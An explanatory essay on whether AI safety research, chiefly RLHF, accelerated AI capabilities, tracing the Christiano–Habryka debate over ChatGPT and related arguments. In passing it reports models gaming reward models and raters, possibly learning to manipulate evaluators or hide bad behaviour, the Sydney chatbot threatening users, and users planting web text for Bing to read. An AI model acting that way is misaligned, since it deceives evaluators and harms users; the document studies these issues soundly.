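# The objection that AI safety research advances AI capabilities: how it has been argued and decided

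## What the objection claims and where it came from

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, whether through accident, misuse or goals their makers never intended. Some of this research also makes the systems better at ordinary tasks or easier to sell, and critics, many of whom worry about AI risk themselves, have said that particular projects did more harm this way than good. The best-known case is from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues tried to make language models follow users' wishes by training them on people's judgements of their outputs. OpenAI then made those models the default in the service it sold to software developers, and it trained ChatGPT in much the same way.

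### The terms

*Capabilities* are what an AI system can do across ordinary tasks such as reasoning, coding and planning, whether or not it does what people want. *Safety research* is harder to define. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) limits technical safety research to work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". The word "merely" means that work that does both still counts, and a good deal of safety work does both. For example, a chatbot that follows instructions more faithfully is both more trustworthy and more useful.

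A *capabilities externality* is a gain in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of safety work. In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Here, those people are everyone who will have to live with more powerful AI sooner. Safety and capabilities can be hard to separate. *Safety and General Capabilities*, part of an online AI safety textbook, gives the example that more capable language models are better at avoiding harmful answers, but their stronger reasoning may also make them better at deceiving people.

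*Acceleration* is how much sooner more powerful AI arrives because of a piece of work. People usually give it in days or weeks, and they estimate it indirectly because nobody can measure it. For example, if a project adds 1 percent to the world's AI research effort for a year, and progress increases in proportion to effort, the acceleration is about three and a half days. If extra effort brings diminishing returns, the acceleration is smaller.

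*Replaceability* is the degree to which others would have produced the same result anyway, and how soon. *Overhang* is unused potential in existing systems that someone can exploit quickly. If developers had waited a few more years to make language models good at conversation, the underlying models would have kept improving, and the first company to try would have shown the public a much bigger jump in capabilities. Some of the time gained by holding back may therefore be lost later.

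### Four premises

Spelled out, the externality objection to a given project runs like this:

1. The work improves capabilities, or draws in investment that will.
2. Others would not have done the same thing soon.
3. Faster progress in AI does harm.
4. That harm exceeds the project's safety benefit.

The conclusion is that nobody should do or fund the work or, in a milder version, publish it. People rarely state all four premises, which causes much of the arguing at cross purposes. Two people who agree about almost nothing else may both defend a project, one because they think its method made no difference to AI progress and the other because they think AI progress is very good.

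Premise 1 is that the work improves capabilities or attracts investment. Researchers can check the first by testing a model with and without the new method, and the second by looking at sales and funding rounds. Each needs its own evidence, because a technique can turn a research curiosity into a product without changing test scores. There is also a general reason to expect the premise to hold for successful alignment work, meaning work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on what might follow human-level AI, raises the possibility that alignment difficulties directly hold back capability development, since nobody can make good use of an uncontrollable system in a product or as an automated researcher. If so, the more successful a piece of alignment work is, the more it speeds up capability development. A critic would then need little further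 argument for premise 1, and the objection would depend mostly on the other three premises.

Premise 2, that others would not have done the same soon, is a counterfactual claim. The relevant evidence is who else was working on the problem, whether they had a commercial reason to solve it, and how long a second group took to solve it independently. The reply that someone would have done it anyway should not end the discussion, though it is often used that way. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, the training on human judgements described above), responded to a version of it in the comments on his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. A commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF regardless, his own work must have been neutral overall. Christiano answered that doing things sooner and in a different way matters, and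 that this is the main kind of effect anyone has in most of science and engineering. He was defending his work, but if arriving early can make a safety contribution real, it can also make a capabilities externality real, so it is more useful to ask how much sooner the work was done.

Experiments on language models cannot settle premise 3, that faster progress does harm, because it rests on forecasts of what more powerful AI will do and on what people owe to one another and to later generations. Faster progress is usually said to do harm by reducing the time available to prepare. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a toy model by Joe Carlsmith in which safety research extends the range of systems that people can handle safely, while AI research in general makes the most advanced systems more capable. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of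 systems for safety work before better ones replace it. However, the paper is about races to build human-level AI, and a doubling of speed is far more than anybody attributes to a single safety project. By the same reasoning, a project that brings powerful AI forward by a week removes roughly a week of safety work. How much that matters depends on which week is lost, since the last week before a dangerous system arrives may be worth more than a week in 2017.

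The remaining premise, premise 4, compares the benefit with the harm. This requires measuring both in the same unit, and there is no agreed unit. Critics sometimes skip the comparison. Another critical argument in the same comment thread was that if RLHF had sped up capabilities, it was net-negative for that reason. Christiano replied that a negative effect has to be compared quantitatively with the positive ones. His logic is plainly right, because premises 1 to 3 establish only that there is some harm, and most worthwhile things do some harm. It is much less clear that anyone can make the comparison he asks for.

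### A piece of bookkeeping

One line of arithmetic shows how the premises fit together. It is a simplification devised here for illustration, and the people in these disputes did not use it:

**net effect = safety benefit − (harm per day of acceleration × days that nobody else would have supplied)**

In an invented example, a safety project has a benefit of 30 units, and each day by which it accelerates powerful AI does 2 units of harm. Compared with a world in which nobody ever does this work, the project brings powerful AI forward by 20 days. If no one else was near the result, all 20 days count against the project, the net effect is 30 − (2 × 20) = −10, and the objection succeeds. If a rival company was close behind and would have supplied 15 of those days by itself, only 5 days count, and the net effect is 30 − (2 × 5) = +20. The researchers' work, its benefit and the harm per day are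 the same in both cases, so the rival's presence alone changes the net effect from negative to positive.

But the rival's version might also have brought some of the safety benefit. If the rival would have supplied three quarters of both the benefit and the harm, the project's own benefit shrinks to 7.5 units and its harm to 10, for a net effect of −2.5. The project is still a mistake, though a smaller one. Replaceability justifies a harmful project only if the capability gain was *more* replaceable than the safety gain. This can easily be true, because a company has a strong commercial reason to build a more obliging chatbot and less reason to study how the training goes wrong. But a defender has to argue for that difference, not just point to the rival.

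Days are a poor measure of some of the effects the formula covers, such as a product launch that sets off a race between companies. An overhang also means that some of the lost days may be regained later. Finally, the formula treats "harm per day" as a positive number, which opponents of premise 3 deny.

### Differential technological development

The principle behind the objection is older than all of the methods critics have applied it to. In *Existential Risks*, a survey of how humanity might destroy itself or permanently ruin its prospects, Bostrom (2002) observed that bans on commercially attractive technologies tend to be breached. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanorobots could destroy humanity. Bostrom thought people could influence how fast various technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He proposed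 what he called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons, and defences against nanorobots should come before many people have nanorobots.

Two details of Bostrom's 2002 version of the principle fit poorly with how people later used it. First, if a development advanced offence and defence equally, Bostrom counted it as neutral for security, or as a gain if a responsible country made it. By that standard, a project that advanced safety and capabilities equally would be acceptable, whereas the externality objection counts every day by which the project hastens advanced AI as a harm. Second, Bostrom wanted superintelligence early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway,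 and that a superintelligence could help with the remaining risks, for instance by shortening the period in which dangerous nanotechnology exists without defences against it. He therefore did not accept premise 3 for AI at that time.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of superhuman AI, applied the principle to AI itself in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). They called for differential intellectual progress, which meant putting progress that reduces risk ahead of progress that increases it. Work on AI safety should therefore outpace work on capabilities, so that the first superhuman AI people build is a safe one. Bostrom had found reasons to hurry by comparing AI with other technologies, whereas Muehlhauser and Salamon compared two kinds of work within AI. By their standard, a safety researcher whose results mostly help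 capabilities is open to criticism. The textbook advice is now that safety researchers should watch the capabilities externalities of their work, and a 2022 proposal tried to define the term formally and measure it.

### Two objections that resemble it

A related complaint is that safety work makes reckless deployment easier. This harm doesn't require faster capabilities progress, because it comes from what people decide to do with a system they already have. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, modelled a version of this mathematically. Binder assumes that humanity faces a constant risk of extinction from other causes, at a yearly rate *b*. Deploying a superintelligent system would end that background risk but might itself be fatal, and the chance that it is fatal falls at a yearly rate *k* as safety work proceeds. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the deployment risk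 falls faster than the background risk accumulates, which is true until the deployment risk reaches *b* / (*b* + *k*). With Binder's illustrative rates of 0.1 percent for *b* and 10 percent for *k*, humanity should deploy once the deployment risk is down to about 1 percent.

A single government or company, though, cares mostly about its own survival, which is less secure than humanity's. A government afraid of nuclear war might assume a background risk of 1 percent a year, and the same formula then makes a deployment risk of about 9 percent acceptable. If researchers publish a safety technique that cuts the deployment risk from 15 percent to 5 percent, that government deploys at once, even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait. Binder calls this a risk compensation effect and concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

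Without the technique, the same government would have waited roughly five years for the risk to fall to 9 percent and then deployed anyway, which is worse than deploying at 5 percent. So the conclusion that the technique does harm also assumes that something, such as a treaty, would have stopped the government during those five years. That is possible, but it makes this an objection about politics, and evidence about benchmark scores or investment has little bearing on it.

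The other complaint is that researchers or companies describe capability work as safety work, sometimes using benchmarks that are named for safety but mostly measure general ability. If that is true of a project, it has almost no safety benefit to weigh against its effect on capabilities. The externality objection, by contrast, applies to sincere work that does make AI safer, which is why it is a painful criticism.

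### The view that faster is better

Some people reject premise 3, and for them a capabilities externality is a bonus. Whether faster progress is good in general is less obvious than either camp tends to assume. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Toby Ord imagined every kind of progress happening a year earlier. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for example because of an asteroid, people trade a year at today's quality of life for an extra year at the much better final level. If humanity is ended by something it invents, the end also comes a year earlier, and people lose a year. Ord took no position on which case is likelier. He also set aside differential progress, where some things speed up relative to others, as a separate kind of intervention. A safety project that also advances capabilities is an intervention of that kind.

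Barnett (2026) argues in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that faster AI would bring medical advances and prosperity to billions of people now alive, and that effects over billions of years are too uncertain to outweigh those benefits. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because nearly a billion people who might have been saved would die in the meantime. He also thinks delay would not, in fact, meaningfully lower the risk. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong, and he expects the same of AI. But this method works only if humanity survives the early failures, which people who fear extinction doubt.

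Bostrom (2026) returns to the question of speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day, so a project that brought a benevolent superintelligence forward by five days would save at most 850,000 lives. With eight billion people alive, and counting deaths alone, the project would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of human extinction by more than about one in ten thousand. Nobody can measure a change in risk that small, so people rely on their general view of whether haste is dangerous. Olle Häggström does not share Bostrom's view. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads the paper as a case for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

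Häggström's reading is fair for the period before human-level AI, but Bostrom also recommends a pause in the paper. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to hurry until human-level systems exist and then wait some months or a few years before full deployment, because he assumes that safety research will go fastest once researchers have the real system in front of them. If that assumption holds, the harm of speeding up AI by a day depends on when the day is saved. Saving a day now may be a gain, while cutting a day from the later pause could be very harmful. Bostrom also deliberately leaves future generations out of the calculation, and he notes his earlier result that, once they are included, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk.

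## Reinforcement learning from human feedback, from 2015 to the dispute over ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system tries something, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more next time. Usually a programmer writes the rule that assigns the reward. That is easy for a video game that keeps score and very hard for a task like scrambling an egg or summarising an article, so RLHF gets the rule from people's judgements instead. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got this to work with modern neural networks on simulated robots and Atari games. The later versions for language models follow the same steps:

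1. People compare attempts and pick the better one. In the 2017 experiments they watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds over a typical choice.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. It gives every attempt a score, and training adjusts the scores until they fit what people chose.
3. The original system practises against the reward model, which can score millions of attempts that no person ever sees.

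In step 2, the reward model turns its scores for two attempts, A and B, into a prediction:

**chance that a person prefers A = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))**

The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73 percent, and with two points more it is 88 percent. Chess ratings work on the same principle.

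With language models, researchers add a penalty to step 3 that keeps the model close to where it started:

**reward = score − β × log(new probability of the text / old probability of the text)**

The number β sets how strict the penalty is. With β at 0.1, a text that has become ten times as likely as before lowers the model's score by about 0.23 points. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on the kinds of text that people compared. It may give high scores to nonsense that is very different from those texts, and training for high scores will then produce nonsense.

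The method is attractive because people can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot demonstrate or define. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback, though nobody knew how to write a reward for a backflip by hand. But Christiano was thinking about tasks where people cannot recognise good work unaided, such as checking a long computer program for a well-hidden flaw. For those tasks he had in mind schemes in which AI systems help the human judge. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides and the judge looks for the weaker case. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into parts and gives them to AI assistants. All such schemes have to learn from expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that was impractical. He worked on RLHF to show that it was practical,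 so that people would take an interest in its deeper problems.

### From a backflip to InstructGPT

Christiano first wrote about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered simulating the human feedback with a computer program, which would have been enough to show that the amount of feedback needed was manageable. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that using real people would be more convincing. A prototype with language models in mid-2017 was not good enough to scale up. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, who wanted to move from RLHF to debate, started a larger team at OpenAI to work on language models.

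*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported that team's first results, from training a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. With 5,000 human comparisons, the researchers could make it continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its continuations to those of the model without this training 86 percent of the time. Summarising went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had become what the researchers called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the article and skipped the irrelevant opening. The paid raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people, perhaps because copying is a quick sign that a summary is accurate. On one summarising task, the researchers agreed with only 46 percent of the raters' choices, where guessing would have given 25 percent.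 The method had worked in that the models learned what the raters rewarded, but this was not what the researchers wanted.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained and supervised the raters much more closely, and this time raters and researchers agreed 77 percent of the time. They also compared RLHF with supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples written by people, and this comparison matters most for the later dispute. Raters preferred a small RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times as large. Part of the advantage came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap at one model size. Even so, by 2020 OpenAI had published evidence that human feedback could improve performance on a useful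 task more than a tenfold increase in model size.

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT project applied the method to whatever customers asked for. The researchers started with GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. About 40 contractors wrote model answers to some of the prompts, and the researchers trained a first version on these answers. The contractors then ranked outputs from best to worst, the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, and they used reinforcement learning to train the first version to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. In the most quoted result, raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent if GPT-3 was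 first given some well-chosen examples to copy. In tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

After RLHF the models did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. Mixing some of the original training back in removed most of the loss, though InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on some of those tests. The researchers counted the low tax as good news for safety, since companies will not adopt a method that makes their systems worse. A critic can count it as bad news, because a method with a high tax would have gone unused and so had little effect on the speed of AI development.

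The critic can also cite the paper as clear evidence that a safety method was commercially valuable. Training the largest InstructGPT model took about 1.6 percent of the computing that had gone into GPT-3, and the researchers concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing in alignment was then more cost-effective than training larger models. The safety gains were also mixed. InstructGPT usually did what users asked even when it was harmful, and when told to be toxic it was more toxic than GPT-3.

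### Christiano's defence

Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to work on theory. In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT launched, he published a defence of the RLHF work he had done between 2017 and 2020.

Christiano claimed that building RLHF had several benefits. Progress on difficult alignment problems is hard before anyone has built the basic solution, partly because few people will worry about a speculative flaw in a method that does not exist yet. Building it also shows which of the feared flaws are real. Many of the more ambitious proposals, including debate, use the same ingredients as RLHF. Safety researchers who have put an idea into practice also know more about which ideas are too complicated to work. The smart copiers are a fair example of what he meant, since they turned an abstract worry about fooling human judges into something researchers could observe. *What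 just happened?*, a retrospective on the field, treats Christiano's public writings as the main arguments that moved alignment researchers towards practical, empirical work.

He then turned to the arguments that the work had done harm. He gave three replies to the charge that RLHF speeds up AI by making it more profitable. The first was that RLHF was not very important to profits at the time, because supervised imitation worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious faults. By the time RLHF did matter commercially, he argued, somebody would certainly have built it. He also expected safety research in general to contribute little to capabilities. He was denying both premise 1 and premise 2, and most of the argument that followed was about this reply.

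His second reply was that it is unwise to slow AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters oppose new ones. The comparison works against someone who wants AI to stay unreliable, but less well against a critic who only wants a few talented safety researchers to work on something else.

The third was overhang. He expected a delay now to make later change more abrupt. He made a similar point about spending. If the first transformative systems already cost $10 billion to train, nobody can quickly leap far ahead by spending ten times as much, whereas at $1 billion somebody might. He thought such effects would undo most of the benefit of a delay.

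Critics also said that RLHF hides problems, because it trains a model out of behavior that looks bad but leaves behavior that is bad and looks fine. Christiano answered that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, and that RLHF makes it easier to create realistic cases of a model misleading its overseers. He also thought that companies without RLHF would probably have turned to other superficial solutions rather than looked for deeper ones. This is surely right for companies with a product to ship.

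Some critics thought RLHF more dangerous than imitation, since a model trained to win approval may learn to manipulate the people who give it. Christiano guessed that the difference was small at a given level of usefulness, but he was unsure. If RLHF did have special dangers, he thought people were much more likely to avoid them by understanding them than by hoping that nobody would think of the method. The criticism he took most seriously was that training on human evaluations cannot work for very powerful systems. He agreed that this would be a strong argument if true, because most of the benefits would then be imaginary, but he did not think anyone had shown it.

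Much later, he added estimates in a footnote. He guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, but not among the top 10. He estimated that his work had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over the period and brought forward the arrival of powerful AI by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of three or four years is three or four days. He also wrote that hastening a ChatGPT-style awakening by a week was not a major harm, because so little work on reducing AI risk was being done each week in 2018.

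### Habryka's case

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that he was "very confused" by the claim that RLHF hardly mattered to profits. ChatGPT had just become a sensation, and he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. He believed ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and he equated the effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He attributed most of this to RLHF.

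On replaceability, he argued that companies had had plenty of time to do the same and had not. He wrote that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but the gap was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. He also said that no other capabilities-focused laboratory had built the infrastructure for RLHF except Anthropic, which he set aside because former OpenAI staff had founded it. However, DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot it trained with RLHF, in September 2022. Irving had moved to DeepMind by then and helped lead that project, so Sparrow is poor evidence that a company with no link to the original group would have done the same.

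Habryka remembered earlier conversations in which Christiano had expected RLHF to have much less commercial effect than it did. As Habryka remembered it, Christiano reasoned that if the lack of RLHF were really holding back products, people who cared about products would already be working on it. Habryka said he might be misremembering. Christiano said his position had always been that others would do RLHF sooner or later, and that his group did it before it was commercially important. Both accounts can be true, but the case still gives reason to doubt the argument that people would already be working on a technique if it were commercially valuable, because RLHF turned out to be worth a great deal to companies that had mostly left it alone.

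Christiano gave other reasons for ChatGPT's success. It was easy to try, and OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to the public, whereas earlier models were for software developers. The underlying model had also improved since GPT-3, and most people had not noticed how good even GPT-3 was. He thought they would soon have noticed anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He added that John Schulman, who ran the ChatGPT team, specialized in reinforcement learning and would have done RLHF or something equally good without Christiano's help. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have avoided RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted this because Schulman wanted to make useful things.

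An estimate of replaceability depends on whose choice is in question, and Christiano and Habryka had different choices in mind in this last exchange. Schulman would count as a replacement if a single researcher had worked on something else, but not if safety-minded researchers in general had left RLHF alone.

### From $10 billion to weeks

At first Christiano found the $10 billion unreasonable. ChatGPT was one of many influences, including better chips, Google's decisions and GPT-3 itself, and he thought that giving each a share that large would add up to far more than the total. He later corrected the mathematics, since the squares of the effects add up when causes are independent. If AI investment typically varies by $100 billion from one possible world to another, 100 independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

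The two men had also been using different totals. Habryka put all AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, of which about $100 billion went to new companies and the rest was spending inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. Christiano said he was probably happy to agree that $10 billion was 2–5 percent of such a total. Another commenter thought the total much too high. He reckoned that if four companies each spent an extra $50 billion in a year, they would each have to hire about 55,000 people, and he guessed $50 billion for the major companies together. Adding the $100 billion for new companies gives $150 billion, of which $10 billion is nearly 7 percent.

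Christiano estimated that a 2–5 percent increase in investment would produce one to two weeks of acceleration, or less than one week if the increase lasted only a year. This is close to proportional, since 2–5 percent of a year is 7–18 days, with some reduction for diminishing returns. He estimated that the whole ChatGPT release, including its other effects, produced one to four weeks of acceleration.

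Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He thought much of the new money would go directly into pursuing human-level AI, and he counted each such dollar as three to five times as harmful as a typical dollar of AI investment. Applied to Christiano's one to two weeks, that multiplier gives 3–10 weeks. The rest has to come from the race between companies, where Habryka saw a small chance of a very large effect, and from his guess that new investment attracts more investment. He worried most about the number of companies now involved, and he expected regulation to be harder with both Google and Microsoft committed. A commenter suggested that regulation might instead be easier, because big companies might welcome rules that burden smaller rivals and a startled public would support such rules.

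| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | $10 billion is plausible out of $200–500 billion | About $10 billion |
| Weight given to that money | No extra weight | 3–5 times ordinary AI investment |
| Acceleration from the release | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | Small, because supervised training would have done about as well | At least half |
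| Would others have built it? | Yes, once it mattered commercially | Not soon |

Habryka said the two estimates for the release were not enormously far apart. He and Christiano disagreed more in the last two rows. Habryka attributes at least four to eight weeks to RLHF and subtracts little for replaceability. On Christiano's figures, most of even the one to four weeks would have happened without RLHF. Christiano also wanted to measure the effect by how much investment was moved forward and by how many months. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement when OpenAI released it in March 2023, then ChatGPT brought the investment forward by only three and a half months.

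These figures are all rough estimates. Habryka himself warned that the multiplier of three to five, which largely determines his estimate, was hugely uncertain. He also raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50 percent after news that it had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, which UBS analysts called the fastest growth of any consumer internet application they could recall. An estimate that can change this much after one news story is useful for little more than orders of magnitude.

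### Would supervised training have done as well?

Experiments can partly answer whether RLHF had good substitutes. The best evidence from before ChatGPT comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who compared InstructGPT with a supervised version of GPT-3. Raters preferred InstructGPT 73 percent of the time, a difference of about one point in the scoring formula above. A chess player with the same expected score would be rated about 175 points above the opponent, which is a clear advantage but leaves the weaker player plenty of wins. "Nearly as well" therefore overstates how well supervised training did, at least with the roughly 13,000 training prompts they used. They did not test how much of the gap more or better examples would have closed.

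Commenters argued over two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had used supervised training for 002 and reinforcement learning against a reward model for 003, and Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons suggesting that the improvement was real but modest. One user disagreed because he had tried 002 in small versions of the Turing test, with poor results, and found ChatGPT far better at conversation on the day it came out. But OpenAI had warned that it might train different models on different data, so neither the comparisons nor his impression can isolate the effect of RLHF.

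Another problem with using 002 as a stand-in for a world without RLHF is that its supervised training included outputs that human reviewers had rated highly. That training used human feedback without reinforcement learning, and it came out of the same company's experience collecting ratings. A company that had never taken an interest in human feedback might not have had 002 either.

In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed from its behaviour that Microsoft had skipped RLHF and used supervised training on chat transcripts instead. Habryka treated this as the missing test of how a chatbot would perform without RLHF. If Branwen was right, the next-best method had given Microsoft a product Habryka called "economically unviable", while ChatGPT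 had withstood months of attempts to provoke it.

Another commenter accepted Branwen's guess but thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Sydney repeated itself a great deal, and neither text-davinci-002 nor Google's LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, did so. Habryka found this plausible but suggested a bet that more supervised training alone would still leave Sydney with much worse failures than ChatGPT. Branwen also pointed out that Sydney could read web pages and that some users planted text online for it to find, which nobody could do to ChatGPT at the time. Microsoft later confirmed that Bing was running on GPT-4, so a weak underlying model was not the explanation.

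Sydney is a single case, its training method is unconfirmed, and its behavior has at least two other possible causes. It did show that the two sides had been measuring different things. Christiano was comparing the typical quality of answers, where supervised training comes fairly close to RLHF. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot to the public has to consider its worst answers, and one commenter suggested that RLHF made the bigger difference there. If so, both men could be right about the models, and Habryka would have the better argument about RLHF's commercial effect.

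Later research strengthened the case for the substitutes. LIMA, a 2023 model from researchers at Meta and several universities, was fine-tuned only by supervised training on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human raters judged its answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003 in 65 percent of cases. But LIMA started from a newer base model, which accounts for an unknown part of that result. Its developers also reported that a hostile prompt could often draw a weak answer from it, which would worry a company.

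Direct preference optimisation, also from 2023, keeps people's comparisons but removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the answer people preferred relative to the one they rejected, with a built-in limit on how far the model may drift. In its inventors' tests, it matched or beat ordinary RLHF on summaries and short dialogues, and by 2025 OpenAI was offering it to customers, according to the *'preference learning' directory* on Branwen's website. This is good evidence that the reinforcement learning step wasn't needed for most of the benefit, but weak evidence for replaceability, because the inventors derived the method from the mathematics of RLHF. Without RLHF in 2017, this alternative would probably not have been available in 2022.

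The evidence goes against the strong version of each man's claim. RLHF was more than a marginal improvement on the supervised training of 2022. But ChatGPT also differed from GPT-3 in having a better base model and a free chat window that anyone could use. No experiment has tested how investors would have reacted to a somewhat worse ChatGPT, which is what Habryka's case most depends on.

### What Christiano conceded

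In the same comments, Christiano said the argument against his work's impact that he found most compelling was that he could have waited for others to build RLHF and spent the time on ideas that work at a smaller scale. Most of the research that was supposed to build on RLHF did not work well with models of GPT-3's size and seemed to start working only later. He had expected debate and similar schemes to become interesting with models the size of Curie, a GPT-3 version with several billion parameters, but he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude.

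*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) shows how sharply a model's ability to use written feedback can depend on its size. The researchers gave models a sentence containing offensive words, along with written feedback, and asked them to correct the sentence. Curie succeeded 9 percent of the time and the 175-billion-parameter version 38 percent. The InstructGPT models did no better than plain GPT-3 at the two largest sizes. Schemes in which AI systems help to criticise each other's work depend on models being able to use written comments on their own work.

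This concession weakens the defence more than the argument about ChatGPT does. Christiano argued that doing RLHF early let people start sooner on the work that came next. If that work had to wait for larger models anyway, the early start gained less than he had hoped, and there is less benefit to weigh against a few days of acceleration. Some benefit would remain, such as the lessons about human raters and the people who learned to do this kind of work.

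Christiano also said that the big argument for a negative impact was about safety-motivated people helping to train language models, and that RLHF was not the main issue. He had rejected a commenter's claim that GPT itself began as an alignment strategy, since Google researchers invented the underlying design and Alec Radford developed the training method at OpenAI for reasons unrelated to alignment. But Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, have since recalled in a recorded conversation that OpenAI's work on making the models much larger took place within Amodei's safety team, partly because forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously. Commenting on that conversation in 2025, a forum user named Lang said an OpenAI employee had told them that another motive was to have models good enough for RLHF. If that is right, RLHF is harder to separate from the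 training of language models than Christiano suggested, and some of the effect of larger models should be attributed to RLHF. However, the evidence for this motive is second-hand, and people with no interest in safety also had obvious reasons to want larger models.

Another criticism is that RLHF was hardly an advance. In another forum discussion, one participant called it the oldest idea in reinforcement learning, little more than a person with a reward button, as in animal training. Someone else replied that rewards learned from people can be optimised further than handwritten ones before the results go wrong, which is progress if that is what one wants to improve. The critic also called the harm of the work "substantial and obvious". His first view weakens the second, because the more obvious an idea is, the sooner somebody else will use it, and the less harm its first developers can have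 done by being early. He could reply, and partly did, that the engineering was hard even though the idea was old.

### After 2023

In the October 2023 interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano whether the billions that had followed ChatGPT had been worth it. Christiano now said plainly that slower AI development would be good on balance. He guessed that the publicity around ChatGPT had been harmful on balance, but much less harmful than a general acceleration of AI, because governments had begun to prepare. He still thought alignment work did more good than harm, since it could significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it sped up AI by anything close to a year.

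Christiano also estimated the effect of overhang. He guessed that if the world slowed AI by a year at that point, it would later lose half or perhaps two thirds of that year as people caught up. If the same holds for acceleration, his estimate of one to four weeks for ChatGPT shrinks to between about two days and two weeks, and Habryka's 8–16 weeks shrinks to between about three and eight. Christiano also valued later time more highly than earlier time, which further reduces the harm from acceleration, though he did not think it reduced the harm to zero.

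One of his arguments in the interview goes too far. He said that if lost time for alignment research were the only reason to dislike faster AI, alignment work could not possibly do more harm than good. But a project could achieve what the whole field would otherwise achieve in a week and bring dangerous AI forward by two weeks, for a net loss of a week's alignment progress. His claim may hold for alignment research as a whole, since stopping all of it to gain time would leave no alignment research to use that time. It can still fail for an individual project, and the externality objection is usually about individual projects.

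He told Patel that RLHF was a simple idea he had expected to happen at some point, and that his contribution was "mostly a case of acceleration". He gave no figure for how much sooner it arrived because of him.

RLHF remained standard for some years. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Rando, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey first circulated in 2023, calls it the central method for the final training of leading language models. Its limits were well known by then. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called the reward model "just a vibe check", a measure of what raters seem to like, and noted that models learn to exploit it if training goes on too long. Karpathy added that nobody had yet convincingly shown large-scale, open-domain reinforcement learning on a language model with a real objective, such as winning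 a game.

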